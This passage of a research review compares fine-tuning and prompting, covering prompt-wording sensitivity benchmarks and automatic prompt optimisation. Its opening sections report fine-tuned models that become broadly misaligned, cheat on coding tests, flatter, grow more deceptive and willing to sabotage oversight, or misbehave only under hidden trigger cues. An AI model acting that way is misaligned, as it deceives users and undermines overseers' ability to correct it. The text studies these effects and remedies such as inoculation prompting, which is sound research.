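The OpenAI study explains the effect with "personas". It compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after training and found a pattern it linked to toxic characters. Strengthening this pattern made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar patterns in four open-weight models and traced them to pretraining text about villains and domination.

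*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects to explanations that treat models like people and instead examines how the training data relates to what the base model already represents. The two accounts may be compatible, since a "persona" could just be a pattern the model learned from stories about bad characters.

Another explanation is that the training data fits more than one rule, like the lamp shop's three examples, which fitted several equally well. Answers containing insecure code fit a narrow rule about code, but they also fit a general habit of harming the user. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises research which found that the general solution is more stable and achieves a lower loss than the narrow one. Training would therefore tend to produce the general habit, even though nobody wanted it.

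Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping training early. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired 93% of the insecure-coding skill by step 8 of 40, before they could detect any misalignment. Across the seven affected runs, the last safe checkpoint had 93% of the skill on average, though only 75% in one run. They counted a checkpoint as safe if its difference from the secure-code model was not statistically significant, so they could have missed a small effect.

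Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules and found no strong run that had better broad alignment without a higher training loss. This need not contradict Schreiber and Goldstein, because a run that stops early usually ends with a higher loss. But it suggests that early stopping gives up part of what the training was meant to achieve. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* concludes that the reason for such broad generalisation is still unknown.

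### Misalignment that returns with the right cue

In the OpenAI study, fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the misalignment from insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* found a similarly fast recovery in its own models, but also found that differences in response length largely explained it. With response lengths evened out, further training could make the models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly.

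Dubiński and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned to remove misaligned behaviour can still misbehave when a prompt resembles its earlier training data. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations, after which it gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. When a system prompt asked for the answer in the form of a Python string, the rate of misaligned answers was ten times higher, though still only 0.41%.

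Mixing harmless and harmful examples in one dataset left a much larger hidden effect. When 20% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time under ordinary conditions but 22.3% of the time with the Python format. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

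The teaching dataset was a less reliable control than it had seemed. When questions came with a note about preparing class materials, GPT-4.1 models trained on the dataset gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o models.

### Asking for the unwanted behaviour during training

The prompts in the training data affect what a model learns from the answers, so a developer can limit the side effects by changing the prompts. Two groups published one such method, inoculation prompting, in October 2025. The developer trains the model on examples with an added instruction to behave in the unwanted way, then leaves the instruction out when using the model.

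In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters, but wanted it to learn only the capitals. They added the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" to every example and left the answers unchanged. Without that prompt, the trained model replied to other questions in English, often in capitals. It used capitals less than a model trained without the prompt, so the method also weakened the trait they wanted.

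The proposed explanation follows from the loss that supervised fine-tuning minimises. If the base model would start an answer in Spanish with a probability of 1/100, the loss for that token is 4.6. If the added instruction raises the probability to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.1, so the model has little left to learn about answering in Spanish. The capitals are still unexpected, so their loss stays high and the model learns to use them.

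Tan and colleagues tested this by first teaching a small Qwen model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish, which it had not done before. The same method worked less well with an assistant called Alice, who wrote in capitals.

Models fine-tuned on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" still wrote insecure code, but gave far fewer misaligned answers on other subjects than models trained without it. Schreiber and Goldstein report that the rate in GPT-4.1-mini fell from roughly 20% to 3%. The teaching dataset probably worked for a similar reason, since the request already explained the flawed code.

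In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on cheating in coding tests, biased ratings of restaurant reviews, flattery in mathematics tutoring and toxic replies on Reddit. The instructions that most strongly produced the bad behaviour before training usually worked best, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between an instruction's initial effect and its success in training. Developers can therefore choose an instruction by testing candidates before training, although this failed on a model that did not yet follow instructions.

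Inoculation is sensitive to wording, so developers who use it to control fine-tuning face some of the same problems they have with ordinary prompts. In the flattery experiment, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective.

Inoculation can also leave a hidden effect that certain prompts trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included answers matching Hitler's biography, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". With no system prompt, most of the resulting models rarely or never gave their name as Hitler. With the training instruction they almost always did, and "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also produced the name at substantial rates. The behaviour seems to depend more on the instruction's words than on its meaning.

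*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that Anthropic has used inoculation prompting to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. It also cites evidence that the method only partly prevents models from learning to cheat in reinforcement learning, and that some of the benefit may come from having any fixed prompt during training. The prompt's content must also matter, because irrelevant instructions worked much worse in two October 2025 studies.

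### The wording of ordinary training prompts

A neutral rewording of the training prompt can change how well a model does on other tasks. *Training Prompt Matters* trained models on one task and then a second, using either the original instruction for the second task or one of 20 paraphrases. Scores on the second task hardly differed between wordings, but scores on the earlier task, and on a third task the models had never trained on, varied widely.

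One of the tasks was to summarise Amazon reviews. When Llama 2 7B was trained with the instruction "Create a concise summary based on the provided Amazon product review", its score on the earlier task was 65% lower than with the original instruction. With "Using Amazon's products reviews provided, create a Summary of the review", it was 91% higher. These are relative changes, so they can look large when the original score is low. For example, a rise from 10 points to 19 is a 90% increase.

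The paraphrases that did the least damage tended to have the lowest loss before training. The paper's explanation, similar to the one for inoculation, is that the weights have less to learn if the prompt already makes the right answers likely. Its method tries about 20 paraphrases on a sample of the data and trains with the one that has the lowest loss. This raised the final average score in all 48 comparisons, by 0.2 to 4.9 points (median 1.2), though forgetting or performance on unseen tasks got slightly worse in a few cases. The typical gain is much smaller than the extreme swings, but the method needs little extra compute.

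A developer who tests only the trained task would miss these differences. The lamp shop could try several wordings of its system prompt, get equally good support replies with each, and still end up with models that differ in how well they write product descriptions.

### From laboratory datasets to ordinary fine-tunes

Most experiments on emergent misalignment fine-tune models on data in which every answer is harmful or wrong, unlike the data a company would normally use. Such data makes the effect easy to detect, and matched controls can show which feature of the data caused it. But the resulting rates can't be used to estimate how often ordinary fine-tuning goes wrong, because researchers chose the data, and sometimes the questions, to bring out the effect.

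In the OpenAI study's more realistic tests, models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks did not become broadly misaligned, but they did become more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight. Human-written data caused broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. These results suggest that ordinary training is unlikely to produce the most dramatic behaviour, though it could still cause subtler problems.

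Fine-tuning a model for a lamp shop is more likely to spread a habit to other tasks, such as giving short answers or promising that a colleague will write today, than to spread malice. Laboratory tests for malice would not detect such a habit. Harmless-looking spillover has occurred in a commercial product from OpenAI, where the habit was using creature metaphors.

To find such changes, the shop could follow the design of *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, which compares a fine-tuned model with both its base model and a harmless fine-tune. The benchmark also tests separately for lost ability, since a model can give a bad answer just because it has become less capable. The results on hidden cues suggest that the shop should include some test prompts that resemble the training data, such as a question about something else in the middle of a refund complaint.

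## Rewording experiments: how much the answer depends on the phrasing

The complaint that prompts are too sensitive to wording covers two different problems for the lamp shop. The shop chooses the wording and layout of its own system prompt, and it can keep a version that works once it finds one. But it can't control how customers write. One may ask "Can I return a lamp?" and another "cna i send lamp back", and both should get the same answer.

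Researchers study both problems with the same kind of meaning-preserving changes. The early experiments mostly changed the layout and found large effects.

### Layout and separators

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, measured how much accuracy depends on layout alone. For each task, their tool, FormatSpread, builds prompt formats that mean the same thing but differ in small ways, such as whether a field name is in capitals, whether a colon or a dash follows it, and whether letters or Roman numerals mark the options. The spread is the accuracy of the best format minus that of the worst.

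Testing 320 formats on 1,000 questions each would take 320,000 model answers. FormatSpread needs far fewer because it concentrates on the formats most likely to be the best or the worst:

1. For each format, it keeps a probability distribution over the format's true accuracy, based on the answers so far.
2. It draws one random value from each distribution and tries the format with the highest value on another batch of questions.
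3. It updates that format's distribution and repeats until it has used half of its budget.
4. It spends the other half looking for the worst format in the same way.

With 51,200 answers, this method estimated the spread to within 1 point. Dividing the questions evenly among the formats came within 4 points.

Sclar and colleagues tested LLaMA-2, Falcon and GPT-3.5 on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with few-shot examples in every prompt. With ten random formats per task, the median spread in accuracy between the best and worst format was 7.5 points. Later papers usually quote the largest spread for LLaMA-2-13B, 76 points. Such extremes depend on how many formats the researchers try, because adding formats can widen the gap but never narrow it. With 320 formats, the larger LLaMA-2-70B had a spread of 88 points on one task and a median of 17. GPT-3.5 had a median of 6.4 and a maximum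 of 56.

In one of the worst cases, the model had to name which of four kinds of stereotype a passage contained. Accuracy was 4.3% with colons after the words "passage" and "answer", and 82.6% without them. Random guessing among four labels would score 25%, so the colons must have made the model consistently favour wrong labels.

The researchers found no simple rule for choosing a format. They looked at sequences of three formats, each one small change away from the last, and accuracy steadily rose or fell in about a third of them, as would be expected if the order were random. A developer therefore can't expect to reach a good format by improving it one step at a time. A format's accuracy on one model also correlated only weakly with its accuracy on another. The format can also change which model scores higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points under one format,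 the other led by at least 2 points under a different format 14% of the time.

In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in newer models. They changed only the character separating few-shot examples, trying 30 punctuation marks and other symbols, including the line break. The table shows percentage scores on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of school and university subjects.

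| Model | Best separator | Worst separator | Average over all 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.0 (line break) | 33.7 (ampersand) | 39.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.2 (exclamation mark) | 30.8 (question mark) | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.0 (exclamation mark) | 41.5 (hash) | 49.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.2 (exclamation mark) | 64.2 (closing bracket) | 73.7 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6 (at sign) | 33.0 (question mark) | 69.3 |

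GPT-4o has the largest gap, but most of it comes from one character, the question mark. The standard deviation of its 30 scores was 8.8 points, and the question mark accounts for more than half of the variance. Few developers would put a bare question mark between examples. The line break, probably the most common choice, was one of the two separators that worked well across the three open model families. The results are more worrying for anyone who ranks models, because Su and colleagues could put Llama, Gemma or Qwen in first place just by choosing the separator.

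They also looked for a cause by having Llama 3.1 8B find an entry in a list. Its accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. Its attention score for the correct entry was 25% higher with line breaks than with spaces.

### Mistakes in the scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, suspected that much of this sensitivity came from how researchers score answers. Many benchmark programs compare the probabilities that the model gives to the answer options and count the most probable option as its answer, without checking the model's written reply. As with Liu and Chu's templates, these probabilities may mean little if the model would not have started its reply with an option's letter.

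The FormatSpread results had already shown that the scoring method matters. When the program checked whether a reply began with the expected answer, 24% of small format changes moved accuracy by at least 5 points. When it ranked the probabilities of the options, only 11% did. Ranking gave steadier results there, but it can also fail badly.

Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. They compared the usual automatic scoring with an LLM judge, which was given the question, the correct answer and the model's reply. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the usual method ranked the answer options by the probability the model assigned to them. Under this method, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, its accuracy averaged 90% and the standard deviation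 fell to 0.005. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the lowest original score probably didn't reflect Gemma's knowledge.

The judge also made rankings more consistent. Among the four open models, the average rank correlation between templates on ARC-Challenge rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the same order every time. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. The paper also reports 0.90 for GPQA Diamond, but that figure includes three proprietary models, which probably beat the other four under almost any wording and so make the order look more stable.

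An LLM judge isn't always necessary. For mathematics problems, Hua and colleagues used a program that recognises equivalent expressions, such as 1/2 and 0.5, and its rankings were as stable as the judge's. The scorer just has to recognise a correct answer in any form.

In a product, however, a change in the answer's form can cause a real failure. If the lamp shop's software forwards a message only when the model's reply starts with "REFUND", it won't forward the message when the model replies "This is a refund request", even though any human reader would accept that answer.

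Better scoring did not remove all of the sensitivity either. For each benchmark, human graders checked one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. They gave the same verdict under every template for 73% of the questions overall, 86% on ARC-Challenge and 52% on GPQA Diamond. More than a quarter of the questions therefore had both right and wrong answers, depending on the template, though Hua and colleagues present the result as evidence of stability. On ARC-Challenge, the graders checked Gemma 2, the model whose accuracy hardly moved, and their verdict on its answers still changed for seven of the 50 questions.

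### The same score with different answers

For example, suppose a model answers three questions under four wordings, scoring 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Question 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Question 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Accuracy | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

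The answers to two of the three questions depend on the wording. Accuracy is still the same under every wording, so its spread and standard deviation are zero.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, use a measure that picks up these changes. Let Y be 1 or 0 for each answer, D the question and P the wording. They divide the variance of Y into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

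The first part is the variance of the questions' averages, which reflects how hard each question is for the model. The second is the variance across each question's wordings, averaged over the questions. The brittleness score is the second part divided by the total.

In the example, the total variance is 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9. The questions' averages are 1, 1/2 and 1/2, which have a variance of 1/18. The variances within the questions are 0, 1/4 and 1/4, which average 1/6. These two parts add up to the total variance of 2/9, and the brittleness score is (1/6) / (2/9) = 0.75.

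Hua and colleagues' steady scores are therefore compatible with high brittleness. Someone choosing between models may care only about average accuracy, but a customer sends one message in one wording, and if the answer is wrong, another customer's right answer doesn't help them.

The brittleness score also needs careful interpretation because it measures a share of the variance, not the number of answers that change.

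| | Always right | Always wrong | Right under half of the wordings | Brittleness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 98 | 0 | 2 | 0.51 |
| Model B | 50 | 40 | 10 | 0.10 |

Model B changes its answer on five times as many questions, but model A has the higher score because almost nothing else about its results varies. Similarly, Romanou and colleagues suggest that wording dominates the variance on the MMLU and GPQA benchmarks because many models have reached similar scores on them.

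In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, Sadrieh (2026) tested whether some wordings are better overall than others. For each question, Sadrieh measured the gap between the model's best and worst scores under different wordings, then compared the average of these gaps with the gap between the best and worst wordings overall. In the three-question example, the average gap is 2/3 and the overall gap is zero.

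Across 11 datasets and four small models that Sadrieh had fine-tuned, an average of 54% of the gap between wordings on single questions did not appear in the overall scores. The share was over 70% on two kinds of task, but 15% on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, because a few wordings did badly on nearly every question. Replacing those wordings would solve much of the problem there, but usually the best wording for one question is not the best for another.

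### Typos, padding and paraphrases

Brittlebench, from a team led by researchers at Meta, covers more kinds of change than the earlier studies. Word-level changes include typos, extra spaces, and split, merged or deleted words. Padding puts five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks before and after the prompt. Augmentation adds material such as a persona or an emotional phrase. Brittlebench also uses paraphrases written by GPT-4o. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy some models lost.

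| Model | Word-level changes | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3 4B | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

Each figure is the loss from the most damaging change of its kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks, so a typical change does less harm. Some changes are also severe. For example, the standard typo setting gives each word a 50% chance of being misspelled, far more often than most customers misspell words. On MMLU, typos lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by only about 2 points. An LLM judge checked 2,400 questions with the riskiest word-level changes and found only five that had lost something needed to answer them.

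Most models' accuracy fell much more with word-level changes than with paraphrases. This fits Liu and Chu's finding that typos change a model's internal state more than paraphrases do. Romanou and colleagues say GPT-4o's paraphrases may also have made the questions easier by using more standard language. That makes it hard to explain why GPT-5 lost 5.66 points on paraphrased questions when a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters lost only 1.18.

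GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might have done better with its normal settings. When the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write out its reasoning, it gave more correct answers overall but was only slightly less sensitive to wording. Three kinds of word-level change lowered its accuracy by 2.38 points with the reasoning and 2.79 points without it.

Wording accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the two commercial ones. These brittleness scores are upper bounds, because the researchers ran each test only once. A model that samples its answers can give different answers to the same prompt, and the formula counts that variation as an effect of wording. This random variation mostly cancels out in average accuracy, so it should distort the points in the table less than it distorts the brittleness scores.

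A single change of wording altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. A swap between two neighbouring models with nearly equal scores is enough to change the ranking, but with six models it still leaves a rank correlation of 0.94. Splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation gave correlations of about 0.9 when the prompt contained no examples, so these edits changed the order only slightly. Padding with quotation marks or line breaks gave correlations of 0.63 to 0.67, which would matter to anyone choosing a model from a leaderboard.

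Changes can also add up. Applying two to the same MMLU questions lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy by as much as 45%, and the result depended on which change came first. Real messages often have several faults at once, though probably milder ones than in these tests.

### Medical questions and rescue decisions

Two more studies from 2026 reach opposite conclusions about rewording in particular fields. Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, argues that even minor rewording makes medical models unsafe, but the evidence is weak. The study used only 100 prompts per condition and older models such as GPT-3.5. Its "accuracy" seems to be the share of valid responses, which fell from 99% to 94% for GPT-3.5. It also replaced "auscultation" (listening to the body) with "stethoscope" as a synonym, which changes the meaning.

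Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, checked their paraphrases more carefully. They study decisions such as whether to shelter an unframed watercolour or a dog wearing a waterproof coat first when rain starts. Models often choose the dog, although the painting is in more danger. To see whether this depended on wording, the researchers had Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrite all 285 prompts. They kept only the 262 rewrites that two other models both accepted.

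Four models answered each paraphrase four times. The table shows how often they chose the person or animal.

| Model | Original wording | Paraphrase | Change in points, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.7% | 11.7% | −3.0 (−6.3 to +0.3) |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.4% | 19.5% | +2.1 (−4.8 to +9.1) |
| Kimi K3 | 16.7% | 15.7% | −1.1 (−5.6 to +3.8) |
| Jev 1.13 | 78.6% | 73.0% | −5.6 (−22.3 to +9.8) |

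None of the changes is statistically reliable, but the intervals are wide, especially for Jev, where the data are compatible with a fall of 22 points. Li and colleagues say that the result does not rule out an effect from arbitrary rewording.

The averages could also hide changes in individual answers, as in the three-question example. With GLM, the share of prompts on which at least one of the four answers favoured the person or animal was 40.08% both before and after paraphrasing, with a 95% interval for the change of −8.6 to +8.6 points. The researchers calculated the interval by resampling groups of related scenes, so its width shows that the share rose in some groups and fell in others. Chance may explain part of this, since GLM sampled its answers. Running the original prompts again would show how much the answers change without any rewording.

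### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest remedy is to make the prompt clearer. Su and colleagues added a line to the prompt identifying the character that separated the examples. Averaged over all the separators, Llama 3.1 8B's score on a common-sense test rose from 29.9% to 57.8%, and Qwen2.5 7B's score on MMLU rose from 49.7% to 63.9%. Other gains were as small as 1.5 points. These averages don't show directly how far the gap between the best and worst separators shrank. A developer can also use a program to search for a better prompt, but Sadrieh's results suggest that even with the best single wording, a model will fail on some questions that it would answer correctly with another.

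Calibration corrects a prompt's bias towards particular answers. In one version that Sadrieh describes, the developer replaces the input with a meaningless one, such as "N/A", and sees which answers the model still favours. Suppose the lamp shop uses a model to sort messages into "refund" and "other", and corrects the bias by division.

| | Refund | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for "N/A" | 0.70 | 0.30 |
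| Probability for a real message | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Real message divided by "N/A" | 0.86 | 1.33 |
| Rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.39 | 0.61 |

The prompt favours "refund" even when there is no message to read, and correcting for this bias changes the answer to "other". A second wording might favour "other", and correcting both should make their answers agree more often. The developer needs access to the model's probabilities and has to measure the bias again for every new prompt. The method suits tasks with a short list of possible answers, so it would help the shop sort messages but not write replies.

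Another remedy is to ask the same question in several wordings and take the most common answer. If each wording were right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, a vote among three would be right 89.6% of the time. In practice, different wordings often fail on the same questions. In the three-question example, a vote among wordings 1, 2 and 3 gets question 2 right and question 3 wrong, so accuracy stays at 2/3, although the answers no longer depend on which of those wordings a customer uses.

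Voting across three wordings would triple the running cost of the shop's cached prompt, from the $480 per million calls in the earlier price comparison to $1,440. Another model would also have to rephrase each customer's message, which would add to the cost and could introduce mistakes. Free-form replies rarely match word for word, so the shop would need some way to choose among them.

A developer willing to change the weights can train a model on many wordings of each example. Sadrieh compared several ways to do this, using two small models (Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B) and two with 8 billion parameters. Sadrieh trained the models on 48 datasets, with several human-written templates for each, and tested them on 11 datasets with tasks that were not in the training data. Most answers were scored by how closely their words matched a reference answer.

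Training on all the wordings shuffled together gave the highest average score in three of the four models, 1.4 to 2.6 points above training on one wording. In the fourth, it gained 4.1 points, but a different schedule scored higher. In tests on the two small models, adding wordings also made answers more consistent, though each extra wording tended to help less than the last.

Sadrieh also examined how the wordings interact during training. Each wording produces its own gradient, and ordinary training averages them. In Llama 3.2 1B, the gradients from at least two wordings had opposite signs on 57% of the weights, and averaging reduced the gradients' size by about a fifth.

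For example, suppose one wording's gradient for two weights is (4, 3) and another's is (4, −2). Their average is (4, 0.5), so the second weight hardly moves. Prompt-TIES, a method from the thesis, keeps only the gradients on the stronger side of each conflict, which gives (4, 3). Before this step, it drops the smallest 20% of each wording's gradient.

The 57% figure exaggerates the disagreement because it counts a conflict whenever any two wordings disagree on a weight's sign, and the datasets had about five wordings each. If the signs were random, five wordings would conflict on 94% of the weights. Some cancellation may also be useful, because averaging weakens what is particular to one wording and keeps what the wordings share.

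Even so, Prompt-TIES and a related method roughly halved the variation across wordings in the two small models, counting only questions that a model could answer under at least one wording. Llama 3.2 1B lost some accuracy as a result. Sadrieh examined six questions that the model had answered very inconsistently after ordinary training. After Prompt-TIES, it gave the same answer under every wording to four of them, but one of those four answers was wrong.

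The advantage disappeared in the two larger models, which Sadrieh trained with LoRA adapters. Sadrieh suggests that updates to LoRA's small matrices do not line up well enough to merge one number at a time. Many developers would use LoRA to save memory, so this is a serious limitation.

Training on five wordings takes about five times as many steps as training on one. At the earlier prices, the lamp shop's run would cost between about $6 and $432, still much less than the cost of preparing the examples. Prompt-TIES also needs a separate gradient for each wording. With five wordings at 2 bytes per gradient, full fine-tuning would need 24 bytes of memory per weight instead of 16.

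The training data also has to contain the right kind of variation. Su and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with randomly varied separators, but it remained just as sensitive to them. They suspect this was because the training data contained no few-shot examples, so the model never saw separators used that way. Sadrieh's models also remained sensitive to wording after training, with a gap between the best and worst wordings equal to 34% of the average score in Llama 3.1 8B and 57% in Llama 3.2 1B.

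## Direct comparisons of prompting and fine-tuning on the same goal

A developer choosing between prompting and fine-tuning needs to know how well each reaches the same goal under the same scoring. Few studies test both this way, and their results conflict on which works better.

### Working a concept into a reply

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran one of the largest direct comparisons of prompting and fine-tuning. The goal was to make a model include a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answers to ordinary requests. They used two instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and two sets of 500 concepts for each model.

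For each concept, the researchers collected 144 synthetic examples. GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 answers that included the concept, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary ones. Fine-tuning used only the 72 answers with the concept. For prompting, a language model turned the concept into an instruction, which they placed before each request.

Wu and colleagues compared prompting with full fine-tuning, LoRA adapters and LoReFT. LoReFT freezes the model's weights and trains a small edit to its internal activations, so it resembles steering, though they count it as fine-tuning.

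An LLM judge gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept (c), how well it dealt with the request (i) and how fluent it was (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer with scores of 2, 1 and 2 gets 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5, a little below the ordinary mean of 1.67. A single zero makes the overall score zero, so a fluent, helpful answer that leaves out the concept scores 0, although its ordinary mean would be 1.33.

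| Method | 2 billion parameters | 9 billion parameters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.68 | not tested | 0.676 |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.615 |

The averages understate how well full fine-tuning did. Wu and colleagues had the resources to test it only on 20 concepts per set and on the smaller model, where prompting and LoReFT both scored just 0.71. Prompting's score rose by half on the larger model, probably because that model was better at following written instructions, while LoRA's fell slightly.

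The design also favours prompting. The prompt names the concept, whereas a fine-tuned model has to infer it from 72 answers. GPT-4o-mini wrote those answers when told to include the concept, so the fine-tuned models were trained to imitate another model's response to a prompt.

Wu and colleagues also steered the models with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate features, but this method scored only 0.165. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used tagged Stack Exchange posts to choose and label the features. This brought the method close to the LoRA score, but prompting still did better.

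### A program that rewrites prompts

In AxBench, a language model wrote each prompt without seeing how well it worked. Developers usually revise a prompt after it fails, and an automatic prompt optimiser does this for them. One such optimiser is GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto), which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *GEPA*. It needs a starting prompt, a way to score answers, and two sets of examples, one for training and one for validation. It then works as follows:

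1. It scores the starting prompt on every validation example and puts it in a pool.
2. It picks a prompt from the pool and runs it on three training examples. It records the model's reasoning, the answers, the scores and any comments from the scoring program.
3. It shows this record to a language model, which diagnoses the failures and rewrites the prompt.
4. It runs the new prompt on the same three examples. If the score improves, the new prompt joins the pool, and GEPA scores it on every validation example.
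5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has used up its budget, then returns the prompt with the best average validation score.

The rule for picking a prompt in step 2 matters. Suppose the lamp shop's pool contains three prompts, with these scores on three validation messages.

| | Broken lamp | Choice of bulb | Refund policy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Prompt B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
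| Prompt C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

GEPA drops prompt C because A does at least as well on every message and better on one. A has the best score on two messages and B on one, so GEPA picks A for revision two thirds of the time and B one third. A program that always revised the prompt with the best average would never revise B, the only one that handles the refund policy. In tests on four tasks, GEPA's rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always picking the prompt with the best average.

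### GEPA and reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used reinforcement learning method that rates each answer relative to others to the same question. In most of their experiments, the model generated 12 answers per question. If right answers earn 1 and wrong ones earn 0, three right answers out of 12 give an average reward of 0.25. Each right answer is then 0.75 above the average and each wrong one 0.25 below it. Training makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable, according to these differences.

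If all 12 answers are wrong, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from the question. GEPA can still learn from the question if the scoring program reports why the answers failed, for example by listing the documents that a search missed.

The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, with LoRA adapters for GRPO. A trial run consists of running the system on one example and scoring the result. GRPO had 24,000 trial runs on each task.

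| Task | Before | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's trial runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several articles) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (finding the articles needed to check a claim) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (using an outside model without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| IFBench (following unfamiliar instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
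| LiveBench (mathematics) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

According to the paper's abstract, GEPA uses up to 35 times fewer trial runs than GRPO. That figure comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 runs but kept searching until it had used 3,593. Over the full searches, GEPA used 3 to 13 times fewer runs than GRPO.

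Most of GEPA's lead over GRPO comes from HotpotQA, HoVer and PUPA. Its lead on LiveBench amounts to less than one question. GRPO scored 6 points higher on AIME, but that test has only 30 problems, which the researchers ran five times each.

The starting prompts left a lot of room for improvement. In the HotpotQA system, the model searches once, reads a summary of what it found and then writes a second search query. The starting prompt for the second query only named the inputs and the output. GEPA's version included an instruction to look for documents that the first search had missed. Someone who knew the system could have included this instruction from the start, so part of GEPA's lead probably comes from how little the original prompt specified.

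GRPO may also have had too little training. After 24,000 trial runs, it had gained one point on HotpotQA and lost one on IFBench. The training lasted 500 steps, and the paper describes accumulating gradients for 20 steps before each update. If these are the same steps, the weights changed only 25 times. Agrawal and colleagues did try several settings by hand. They also found a similar gap with full fine-tuning, but they report that test only for a simpler version of HoVer.

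GEPA also works on closed models. On the same six tasks, it raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score from 53.0 to 65.2 for a total of $86. Prompts that GEPA had optimised for Qwen3-8B, used unchanged, raised GPT-4.1 mini's score to 62.0, about three quarters of the gain from optimising for GPT-4.1 mini directly. Developers may therefore not need to redo all their prompt work for each new model, at least when the prompt mostly explains the task.

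### Later tests of GEPA

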